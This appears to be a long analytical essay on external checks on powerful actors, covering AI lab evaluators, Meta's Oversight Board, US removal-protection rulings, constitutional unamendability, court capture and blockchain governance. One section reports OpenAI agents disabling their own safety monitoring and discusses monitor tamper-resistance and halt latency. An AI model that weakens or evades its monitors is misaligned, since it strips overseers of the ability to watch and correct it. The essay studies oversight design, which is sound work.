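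The city of Amsterdam tested Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation, and abandoned it before putting it into general use. An early version wrongly flagged too many applicants with a migrant background, so the developers adjusted its training data. When the city tried the revised model on real applications in 2023, it was biased against other groups and did not outperform the caseworkers. This early success is public because the city later gave journalists access to the model and the test results.

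Amsterdam's check worked even though the city ran it, because the city wanted to know the answer and was willing to lose its investment. The pollution board in Gujarat had a similar attitude. Checks that stopped an unwilling operator this early are harder to find, partly because such an operator has little reason to publish the refusal. A public register could record every automated system an agency proposes, each verdict on it and what the agency did next. Researchers could then count the refusals as well as the scandals, if someone other than the agency kept the register.

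## Outside checks on AI developers and platforms

Amsterdam let outsiders examine a model it owned. In September 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face had alarmed the public, two leading AI developers promised to go further. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, pledged to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's work, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the same promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

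An AI developer is the operator, and its models are the controllers. An evaluator performs only half of an admissibility check. It may conclude that a model is dangerous, but someone else decides whether the developer can train, use or sell the model. In late 2026, the developer itself nearly always made that decision.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic chose METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, as an independent evaluator. Six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so the evaluators see that material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic can't veto the conclusions,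 according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions.

METR is funded mainly by donations and takes no money from AI companies or from employees of the leading ones, though it uses large amounts of free access to their models. In Gujarat, auditors reported more truthfully under a set of reforms that included stopping factories from choosing or paying them. AI companies don't pay METR, but Anthropic chose it and can end the arrangement.

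Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few people, is too close to those it would be checking, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

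METR's published reviews are more critical than this would suggest. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but wrote that the company's evidence did not establish this. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that the risk was low, this time from models as of mid-July, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

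A captured reviewer would be unlikely to offer such criticism. But neither review overturned the company's main conclusion, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if METR judged a model too dangerous to keep running. METR could publish that judgement but could not switch the model off.

### What redaction removes

METR published its largest report on Anthropic on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, although 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If they are right, overseers have less and less time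 to examine each model before the next one arrives.

Readers can see the conclusions of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but they can't check much of the reasoning behind them. The report says that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and that it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

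A similar right had made little difference a few months earlier. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and approved which non-public information it could disclose. METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. An evaluator that accepts such a right can't know in advance how much the company will remove.

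Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of Britain's House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the unredacted November report. On 4 December White (2026), who heads the company's British and Irish business, refused because the redacted material was commercially sensitive, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a reason not to publish the report did not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. That would be a sensible compromise, because competitors would learn nothing unless the committee leaked the report, and a body that Anthropic did not choose could compare METR's conclusions with the evidence. The committee would need its own experts to make that comparison.

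### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors, outside researchers who work within OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. It takes no payment. OpenAI approves each team member, decides on every request for more access, and may ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined.

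But it may not publish results about models that exist only inside the company. This is a serious gap because developers' strongest models are often unreleased. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, so one body other than management will see them. But the committee's decision whether to act on them is still internal to OpenAI.

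Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to control them, and whether anyone could detect this from the models' reasoning. The six may talk freely to employees on a list OpenAI keeps. If anyone else approaches them, they must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

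If an engineer who isn't on the list believes that a colleague has quietly turned off a monitor, they may well say nothing once they learn that OpenAI will hear of the conversation. Even if an approved employee reports the same thing, Apollo can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. There is a case for this limit on publication, since employees can be mistaken and a published rumour is hard to take back. Apollo can also report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which at least gives readers a reason to ask why.

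Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the assessments, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

By early December Apollo was also complaining about the scope. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If a problem is equally likely to lie in any of ten parts of the training, even an excellent assessor who sees only one part will miss it nine times out of ten.

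Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but finds that it falls short of Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire, which studies models' inner workings, is closer to a contractor than a check, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. METR, which examines misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, has more freedom because it sets its own priorities within that run.

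### Auditors by the end of the year

OpenAI presents these assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

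The accord therefore covers companies that had not promised embedded evaluators. But each company hires its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the reform, and does so before the minimum standards exist. A company could choose the firm whose view of what an audit involves suits it best. The standards could still correct this by requiring someone else to recheck the audit, or by stopping companies from replacing an auditor who had reported a fault.

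A company can also refuse a voluntary check for one model and accept it for the next. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. In a December letter, White nevertheless praised the company's continuing work with Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic can withhold one model and continue that work because nothing obliges it to submit every model.

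### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Evaluators can warn a company's directors but have no say in choosing them. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026) describes this arrangement, which Anthropic set out in October when it filed to sell shares to the public. The trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, so they do not gain directly, as shareholders would, when a risky product raises the share price.

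The seven co-founders decide almost everything else. They hold a single share through a joint company that carries 50.1% of the vote. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would not reduce that vote. Their control ends once fewer than three of them remain in the joint company for 90 days.

The trust is a slow check. If the directors approve a release that the trustees consider reckless, the trustees can replace them, but the model may be on sale before the new directors meet. The trustees also need to learn of the plan in time. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Anthropic wrote that it must notify the trust of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. It also wrote that its board chose the first trustees and that the trustees elect their successors, which reduces the company's influence over the trust over time.

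The trust's power has no end date, but under the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Suppose, for illustration, that an amendment requires 75% of all votes and that the founders' 50.1% share counts in full. The founders could then block any amendment, which would protect the trust from investors who want faster releases. To pass one, the founders would need another 24.9 percentage points, or about half the votes that everyone else holds. In a dispute between the trust and the founders, the outside shareholders would decide whether the trust kept its powers, and many of them would have bought their shares for profit.

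### Meta's Oversight Board

Unlike these arrangements, Meta's Oversight Board has faced many years of disagreement with the company it checks. It began taking cases in 2020 and reviews Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Meta has to carry out the board's ruling on a post unless doing so would break the law. The board may also recommend changes to Meta's general rules, but Meta has to respond to these recommendations, not adopt them.

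Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust, to which it committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. Meta can't take the money back after a ruling it dislikes. This protects the board much better than a yearly fee would, but the board still needs Meta to add money when the trust runs low.

By the board's own count at the end of 2025, Meta had carried out or was working on about three quarters of more than 300 recommendations. That is a respectable share for advice that nobody can enforce, but it is hard to interpret. Suppose a board makes 75 small requests and 25 that would cost the company money. The company could reach 75% by accepting only the small requests or by accepting three quarters of each kind. A board that wants a good record also has a reason to ask for what the company already planned to do.

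Meta made some of its most important decisions without the board. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. In April the board said that Meta had announced the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure, and called on the company to assess their effect on human rights. The board could overturn Meta's decisions on individual posts under the new rules, much as the Australian tribunal could cancel individual debts, but it could not restore the old rules. Its binding power also does not cover how Meta's algorithms rank the posts that stay up, which probably affects far more people.

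The board has also had trouble getting evidence from Meta. In 2021, it asked about cross-check, a system that gave prominent users extra review before Meta removed their posts. Meta said the system affected only a small number of decisions. The Wall Street Journal then revealed, using leaked documents, that cross-check had covered 5.8 million users in 2020, and the board publicly complained that Meta had not been fully forthcoming.

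### A monitor that agents could reach

OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its AI agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring of them, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). By November the company had tightened its controls, which it describes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. It requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

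The monitoring in these incidents failed Anderson's second condition for a reference monitor, which is that nobody can alter it. If an agent has permission to change its monitor's settings, the monitor works only as long as the agent leaves them alone. In a diagram like those of Everitt and colleagues, an arrow would run from the agent's decision to the check. The remedy is to remove the agent's permission to change the settings, whatever the agent was trying to do.

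The incidents are much weaker evidence about intent. An agent may remove a monitor as it would any program that slows its job down, or because it has learned that unwatched agents get away with more. The logs would look much the same in either case. OpenAI thought the behaviour might be a "benign" excess of persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation. Researchers could test the persistence explanation by giving an agent the chance to weaken a monitor that does not obstruct its task. If the agent did so anyway, persistence would be a poor explanation.

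The halt system is a clear improvement because it gives OpenAI a central way to stop a job. But the 35 seconds are counted from the order to stop. An agent that takes ten actions a second can take another 350 after the order, and if nobody notices the problem for a day, it will already have taken more than 860,000. Stopping the agent also doesn't recall messages it has sent. And because OpenAI operates the system, it offers protection against the company's models but does little if the company decides to keep a dangerous one running.

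Outsiders can at least test whether the monitors work. Mowshowitz notes that METR has run one such stress test with OpenAI and has a preliminary agreement for another. These tests may be more useful than a general opinion on a model's character, because an evaluator who gets past a monitor has found a specific fault that engineers can fix.

### Giving the government a veto

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals on the most advanced AI, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The table compares the proposals with existing and promised checks.

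| Check | Who appoints it? | Who pays? | What may it see? | Who may redact or delay its report? | Can it stop anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic chose METR | Donors; Anthropic gives free use of its models | Much of what an employee sees | Anthropic may redact, but not veto | No |
| Assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | METR and Transluce take no fee | Selected models, records and staff | OpenAI may redact and request delays | No |
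| Auditors under the accord | Each company | Presumably each company | Not settled | Not settled | No such power announced |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees elect successors | Trustees may not directly hold stock | Notice of certain major actions | It has no duty to publish reports | Indirectly, by replacing directors |
| Oversight Board | Meta chose the first leaders, who helped choose the rest | A trust that Meta funds | Case files and Meta's answers | Meta may decline to answer | Yes, for single posts |
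| Congressional proposals | The government | Presumably the government | Depends on the bill | Depends on the bill | Yes |

The three proposals use the blocking power differently. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so the model would stay off the market if the regulator did nothing. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. This may make a decision to block a model harder to defend, because the company could argue that it had broken no standard.

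The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, goes furthest in overseeing companies from the inside and would place government evaluators there. They could examine models that a company uses but never releases, which approval at release would miss. The draft would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In that time, at the pace METR estimated, Anthropic's models would make as much progress as previously took about three years.

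Some of the companies want rules like these. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asked for mandatory risk assessments, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also asked for a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

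The objection that outside checks would favor established AI companies has some merit. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million. A compulsory wait of the same length for every company could also keep the leader ahead. And a new regulator would have to hire people who understand advanced models, most of whom have worked for the companies or hope to.

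Supporters can reply that the proposals concern the most advanced models, so a small company would be largely unaffected until it built one. The leading company would also be the first to have to wait. Without the wait, its models could help build their successors and its lead might keep growing. A large company's support for regulation is no more proof of capture than Olney's letter about the railroads was. Olney recommended supervision in name only, and a power to block the companies' main products goes well beyond that. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, although a company that wanted a friendly federal regulator would have good reason to ask for such an override.

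Lawmakers could still weaken the bills before passing them, for example by letting the companies choose the evaluators or decide which models count as dangerous. Even a strong act would leave the regulator open to pressure from above. A regulator in the Commerce Department answers to a secretary whom the president can dismiss, so a company with friends in the White House might get a refusal reversed without persuading the regulator.

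## Rules that rulers cannot change, in constitutions and on blockchains

Congress has long protected some regulators from this kind of pressure by letting a president fire them only for certain reasons. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has five members with seven-year terms. By statute, a president could remove one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these. He told them their service didn't fit his administration's priorities. ABA Journal describes the firings as part of a broader campaign to put loyalists in charge of independent agencies.

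Slaughter sued and lost. On 29 June 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the protection was unconstitutional. They reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who answers to the voters, so anyone who exercises that power must answer to the president. They also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case in which the court upheld the same protection for the same agency.

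The majority had a point about accountability, since a regulator whom no elected official can remove is another of Hurwicz's guards whom no one guards. But the statute allowed removal for misconduct and barred it only for disagreement. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor accused the majority of settling "one of the oldest debates in American history" on its own (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

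The president can now probably fire members of dozens of similar commissions at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The president could probably also fire members of the proposed AI regulator, even if Congress made it a separate commission instead of placing it in the Commerce Department, because the majority in *Slaughter* counted writing and enforcing rules for private companies as executive power.

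Congress could still take powers back from the agencies, or require a quorum or a supermajority before a commission acts, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Suppose a commission has three members from the president's party and two from the other, and needs four votes to act. The president's side can't act alone, and firing the other two leaves it with only three votes. This works well if companies need the commission's approval, because a commission that can't act approves nothing, but badly for a body like the FTC, which has to act to stop anyone. Justice Neil Gorsuch added that Congress might need enough votes to override a veto, since few presidents would sign away such power.

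### A central bank that has held so far

On the same day, five justices protected the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. In August 2025 Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over an allegation, which she denies, that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. No president had fired a governor in the bank's 111-year history, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026). The law lets a president remove a governor only "for cause", and the government argued that courts could not review the president's view of what counts as cause.

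The majority rejected that argument. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the majority upheld the protection because the Federal Reserve resembles two national banks from the country's early decades, which also had some independence. The majority required notice and a hearing before any removal, and let Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continued. The Federal Reserve is so far the only exception to the rule in *Slaughter*, and few other regulators have a comparable history.

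The justices did not decide whether the allegation, if true, would be sufficient cause. The White House has since set up a committee to hear the case, made up of Trump's top economic adviser, his choice for labour secretary, and the head of another agency, whom he appointed. Cook has refused to appear. Her lawyer called the panel a façade for a decision already made, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing' in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026) gives the hearing date as 14 December. A hearing before people the president chose is weak protection by itself, but Cook can also challenge the result before judges he can't fire, which protects her more.

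### Clauses that no majority may amend

Congress can repeal a law that protects a regulator. Constitutions are usually harder to change, and some contain clauses that nobody may lawfully amend. Germany's 1949 constitution, for example, forbids any amendment that would affect the principles of human dignity and democracy. Roznai (2017), in *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability*, found such clauses in 17% of the constitutions enacted worldwide between 1789 and 1944, 27% of those from 1945 to 1988, and 53% of those from 1989 to 2013.

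Many of these clauses have a gap. Imagine a constitution with three articles:

1. No recovery policy may cause more than 100 wrongful debts.
2. Nobody may amend Article 1.
3. Parliament may amend this constitution by a two-thirds vote.

Parliament can't raise the limit directly, but the text allows it to delete Article 2 under Article 3 and then raise the limit by a second vote. Roznai (2014) points out that most of the world's unamendable clauses don't protect themselves, and that in practice legislatures can amend them. Portugal's 1976 constitution, written after a revolution, protected collective ownership of the main means of production from amendment. In 1989 parliament removed that principle from the protecting clause.

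Drafters can close the gap by making Article 2 cover itself. If they haven't, a court may read that protection into the article, but it needs a theory of why a legislature with the power to amend the constitution can't amend all of it. Without one, the later rule would normally prevail over the earlier one.

Roznai answers with a theory of delegation. The people have the power to make a constitution, and through its amendment clause they entrust a lesser power to some institution, such as parliament. Because the institution holds this power on trust, it can amend the constitution from which the power comes but can't destroy or replace it. The people themselves can still make a new constitution.

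It is hard to tell when a decision counts as the people's own. Even if 80% of today's voters want to remove a clause, the theory may still treat their amendment as an act of the lesser power, and judges will decide whether it went too far. But without this limit, any government with a two-thirds majority, even a temporary one, could remove the conditions under which voters could later replace it.

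India's Supreme Court adopted a similar theory even though India's constitution has no unamendable clause. In 1973, seven of thirteen judges held that parliament could amend any part of the constitution but could not destroy its "basic structure". In 1976, Indira Gandhi's government tried to get around this ruling with an amendment declaring that parliament's power to amend had no limits and that no court could review its use. The court struck down those provisions in 1980, reasoning that parliament could not use a limited power to make that same power unlimited. Courts can therefore use the doctrine to block the two-step method even where the constitution does not mention it.

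It also gives judges great power, including over their own institution. In 2015 the court used the doctrine to strike down an amendment that would have given ministers and outside members a role in choosing senior judges, so the judges kept control of appointments. They may have been right that ministers would have abused the new system, but they were ruling on their own power, and parliament had no lawful way to overrule them.

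### Changing the judges and leaving the text alone

A government that can't change a protected rule may be able to choose who interprets it. India's government tried this the day after the 1973 ruling, when it passed over three judges from the majority and made one of the dissenters chief justice.

Hungary's government did it more thoroughly. In 2010 the Fidesz party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to amend the constitution alone. A committee with one member from each party in parliament nominated constitutional judges, so Fidesz needed other parties' support. Fidesz made the committee's membership match the parties' shares of seats, which gave it control of nominations. It then enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15. A majority on the old court would have required filling six vacancies, but with four new seats, Fidesz needed only four vacancies to hold eight of 15. By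 2013 it had chosen most of the judges. It also barred the court from reviewing the content of constitutional amendments.

A government can capture a court without amending the constitution, as Poland's did. The Law and Justice party won a majority in October 2015, but not the two-thirds needed for amendments. The outgoing parliament had just elected five judges to the Constitutional Tribunal, two of them for seats that would not become vacant until after the new parliament met. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the new government, refused to swear in any of the five, and the new parliament elected five others. The Tribunal ruled that three of the original elections were valid and two were not. Duda still did not swear in the three, and the government declined to publish a later judgment against its changes to the court. By the end of 2016, a new president of the Tribunal had let the government's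 judges take the disputed seats.

The text about the Tribunal's independence did not change. In the benefits example, this would be like keeping the limit at 100 but letting the agency choose who counts the debts. The old majority had also tried to fill two seats early, which let Law and Justice present its own appointments as a response to an abuse.

A court is hard to repair after this. In 2024 a government formed by the former opposition stopped publishing the Tribunal's rulings, arguing that it was no longer a lawful court. The argument was serious, since the European Court of Human Rights had ruled in 2021 that a panel with one of the disputed judges was not a tribunal established by law. But a government that wanted to ignore an honest court would do the same thing and would also say that it was defending the constitution.

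Colombia's Constitutional Court resisted similar pressure. Álvaro Uribe, a very popular president, wanted a third term in 2010, and his supporters in Congress had passed a law for a referendum to allow it. Five years earlier, the court had accepted an amendment allowing a second term, but it struck down the referendum law by seven votes to two, partly because a third term would have upset the balance between the president and the institutions meant to check him. Uribe accepted the ruling and left office.

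The appointment rules probably helped. Colombia's Senate elects nine judges for single eight-year terms. The president nominates candidates for only three of the seats, and two other high courts nominate for the rest. In Hungary, one party could both nominate and elect judges. The comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the rules, since Uribe might have behaved differently from Hungary's leaders under any rules.

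### Contracts that carry themselves out

Officials can refuse to publish a judgment. Smart contracts are appealing because they are programs that hold the money themselves and don't need officials' cooperation. They are the most literal case of a controller under fixed rules. On Ethereum, the blockchain where many of them run, every computer that keeps the ledger reruns the contract's code and rejects any payment that doesn't follow from it. By default, not even its author can edit a contract after it is published.

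Nobody can fix mistakes in a contract that cannot be changed. Many developers therefore publish a contract that fetches its instructions from a second contract, and let someone replace the second one. Often the holders of a tradable token vote on whether to replace it, with one vote per token. A majority of votes can then change the rules, much as an amendment clause allows changes to a constitution.

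Two devices make such changes safer. A timelock delays an approved change, often by two days or more, so that users who object can take their money out first. A council may also hold a key that cancels a change during the delay. ENS, which runs a naming service on Ethereum, gave a council this power in 2024 and set it to expire after two years. The council could not propose anything, so an attacker could not have stolen funds just by capturing it. There is good reason for an expiry date, because a council that can cancel any change could also cancel its own abolition. AgentCity applies the same idea to AI agents by letting only the human panel change its constitutional parameters.

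In 2016 Ethereum's users overrode code that was supposed to be final. The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract, had collected about $150 million in ether, Ethereum's currency. Its terms said the code took precedence over any description of it. In June someone used a flaw in the code to withdraw the same money repeatedly, and moved about a third of the fund into a separate contract. The fund's rules kept the money there for several weeks, which gave everyone else time to react.

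Ethereum's developers released new software that moved the money into a contract from which investors could reclaim it. In an informal poll weighted by holdings, 87% supported the change, though holders of only about 5.5% of all ether took part. The poll had no legal force, and the change succeeded because most of the people who ran the network's computers installed the new software. Those who refused kept the old ledger running as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic, on which the withdrawal still stands.

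So a contract that nobody can edit still depends on people continuing to run software that respects it. The rule still offers some protection, because overriding the code takes broad agreement among people who can't easily coordinate in secret, and those who disagree can keep running the old version. In 2017 another coding error froze more than 500,000 ether, and this time the community declined to make an exception for the owners. A minister who wants to raise a limit in an agency's database doesn't need such broad agreement, and opponents can't keep the old limit in force.

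### When the votes are valid

Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency meant to be worth one dollar, lost about $180 million in April 2022 although its voting rules worked as written. The rules let a two-thirds majority carry out an emergency proposal one day after someone submitted it. An attacker submitted a proposal to hand over the project's funds and waited a day. Then, in a single transaction lasting a few seconds, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion, used it to acquire more than two-thirds of the votes, passed the proposal, and repaid the loan.

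The two-thirds rule was meant to ensure that people with a large stake in the project agreed. The contract counted votes but did not check whether the voters would still have a stake a minute later. The delay came before the vote, when nobody had reason to think that the proposal could pass. Many projects instead count only votes that people held before a proposal appeared, and put the delay after the vote.

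In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, the media scholar Nathan Schneider writes that he used to think online communities needed strict code at the base, because users could trust that whoever ran the server could not override it. He has become less sure, partly because blockchain organisations have been gamed and hacked so often. He now suggests giving each community an AI agent that follows both the letter and the spirit of a plain-language constitution. Such an agent might have refused Beanstalk's proposal, but it might also approve a bad proposal if someone argued for it cleverly, which is the weakness that led designers to prefer fixed code.

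A newer approach keeps the fixed code and gives a veto to a different group. Lido pools its users' ether to earn the rewards that Ethereum pays for helping secure its ledger. Holders of Lido's own token vote on its rules, but most of the money at risk belongs to depositors, who may want something else. Since mid-2025, a system called dual governance has let depositors object by locking up their deposit receipts. Once the locked receipts reach 1% of the pool, approved changes must wait at least five days longer, and the wait can grow to 45 days as more depositors join. At 10%, changes stop until the objectors have had a chance to withdraw their ether.

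The depositors can't write rules, and the token holders can't cancel the depositors' right to leave before a new rule takes effect. An attacker would have to win over both groups, or buy enough of Lido's token and act before depositors notice. For an initial period, committees can also suspend the design in an emergency, which gives insiders a way around it. The design's record is still too short to show much. Even years without a veto would be hard to interpret, because the threat of one may have deterred bad proposals, or nobody may have intended to make any.

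Lido's veto would be hard to copy in government because it relies on depositors being able to take their money elsewhere, which reduces Lido's earnings. A person who receives a wrongful debt notice can't withdraw from the state, and if claimants give up, an agency that wants to save money may welcome it. A claimants' veto would have to stop the policy itself, as a court order does.

### A check that a successor inherits

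Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, models what can happen when a government installs a sound check in good faith and then loses an election. Governments that use AI for administration need a layer of rules, tests and records to show that the AI's decisions are lawful. This layer passes or flags each proposed action. A successor with other aims inherits the layer and can submit draft after draft to learn where the boundary between passed and flagged actions lies. Peterson calls this boundary the alignment surface.

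As with any imperfect check, the risk of a harmful draft passing grows with the number of attempts and the number of departments that use the system. If each draft has a 1% chance of both passing the check and doing lasting damage to democratic controls, a limit of five drafts keeps the chance of at least one such draft to 5%. If ten departments use the same system and each allows five drafts, the chance is 39%.

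In Peterson's simpler version, x is how much of the administration uses the system and s is how standardised its review is, both from 0 to 1. The chance that a hostile successor finds a harmful action that passes is

p = 1 − e^(−μ), where μ = μ₀ + ηxs.

Here μ₀ is the risk that exists without the system, and η measures how easily insiders can learn from its responses. Better safeguards reduce both. Standardisation also has a benefit, because clear rules and records make openly illegal acts easier to catch. If F₀ is the chance that open abuse succeeds, the chance that either kind does is

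F = 1 − (1 − F₀)e^(−μ).

The table uses invented values, with μ₀ = 0.05, η = 0.5 and x = 1.

| Standardisation (s) | Open abuse succeeds (F₀) | Quiet abuse succeeds (p) | Either succeeds (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 5% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 26% | 37% |
| 1 | 10% | 42% | 48% |

The first round of standardisation makes the country safer by removing most of the open abuse, but the second removes little more and makes quiet abuse much easier. Governments may not be able to stop after the first round, because as a system handles more cases, officials have less time to look at unclear ones, so it needs more standard rules. Peterson adds that a temporary push for efficiency can have lasting effects, since later governments inherit systems that are hard to undo.

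The result follows from the assumptions, and no data yet show how large η is. Learning a rule does no harm if the rule expresses exactly what the public wants, which is a good reply to the main concern in the model. An agency that discovers exactly where the limit of 100 wrongful debts lies has learned only how to comply. The danger is in cases the law leaves unclear, such as whom to investigate first, and this is also where it arises in Peterson's model. A government could use standard tests for clear questions and keep courts and independent officials for the others, although it would lose some of the savings for which it bought the system.

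The governments of Hungary and Poland captured courts without any AI, so a traditional bureaucracy is no guarantee against this. But they needed years and many willing people, and their opponents could see much of what they were doing. Peterson gives the example of an executive who wants to quietly turn a regulator against political opponents. With human staff, the executive has to persuade many officers to apply the rules selectively, and any of them may refuse or tell a journalist. A language model can produce the justifications for all the cases at once.

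Peterson doesn't recommend giving up audits or standard rules. In the model, records that help outsiders find and reverse abuse reduce the risk, while feedback that helps insiders adjust their drafts increases it. A government could therefore limit how many versions political appointees may submit, separate the staff who test policies from those who carry them out, and make appeals faster. A hostile successor may try to repeal these safeguards, but it would have to do so openly and before it had learned how the check responds.

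### Institutions that need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on them. Employers need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, including the officer who might refuse an order. If AI takes over these roles, institutions could drift away from human interests even if nobody stages a coup and no AI system seeks power. People could still vote, but those in power would have less reason to care about the result. The effects could also spread from the economy to the state, for example if companies that no longer need workers use their profits to influence the law.

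On this view, a constitution works largely because a ruler who ignores it can't be sure that others will obey. In December 2024, for example, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Staff blocked the doors, commanders did not carry out orders to drag members out, and within hours the members who had got inside voted to end martial law. Four months later the Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon, and the judges included one he had chosen. Automated security forces that followed the president's orders would have tried to drag the members out, although designers could also build such forces to refuse unlawful orders.

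But institutions can need people and still treat them terribly, as slave plantations did. Being needed protects people only if they can withhold what others need from them, which takes unions, free movement, courts or at least the safety of acting in large numbers. Some of these protections might survive even if people's work became less valuable.

Many democracies also look after people whose work they don't need, such as the very old and the severely disabled. Norway has remained a stable democracy although oil gives its government a large income that doesn't depend on its citizens' work. These examples count against the simple version of the argument, that rights disappear as soon as labour loses its value, but less strongly against the version that Kulveit and colleagues put forward. Norway had strong institutions before it found oil, its government still needs officials and soldiers,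 and most old people have relatives who work and vote. No country has yet had to keep its institutions accountable when it needed hardly anyone's work.

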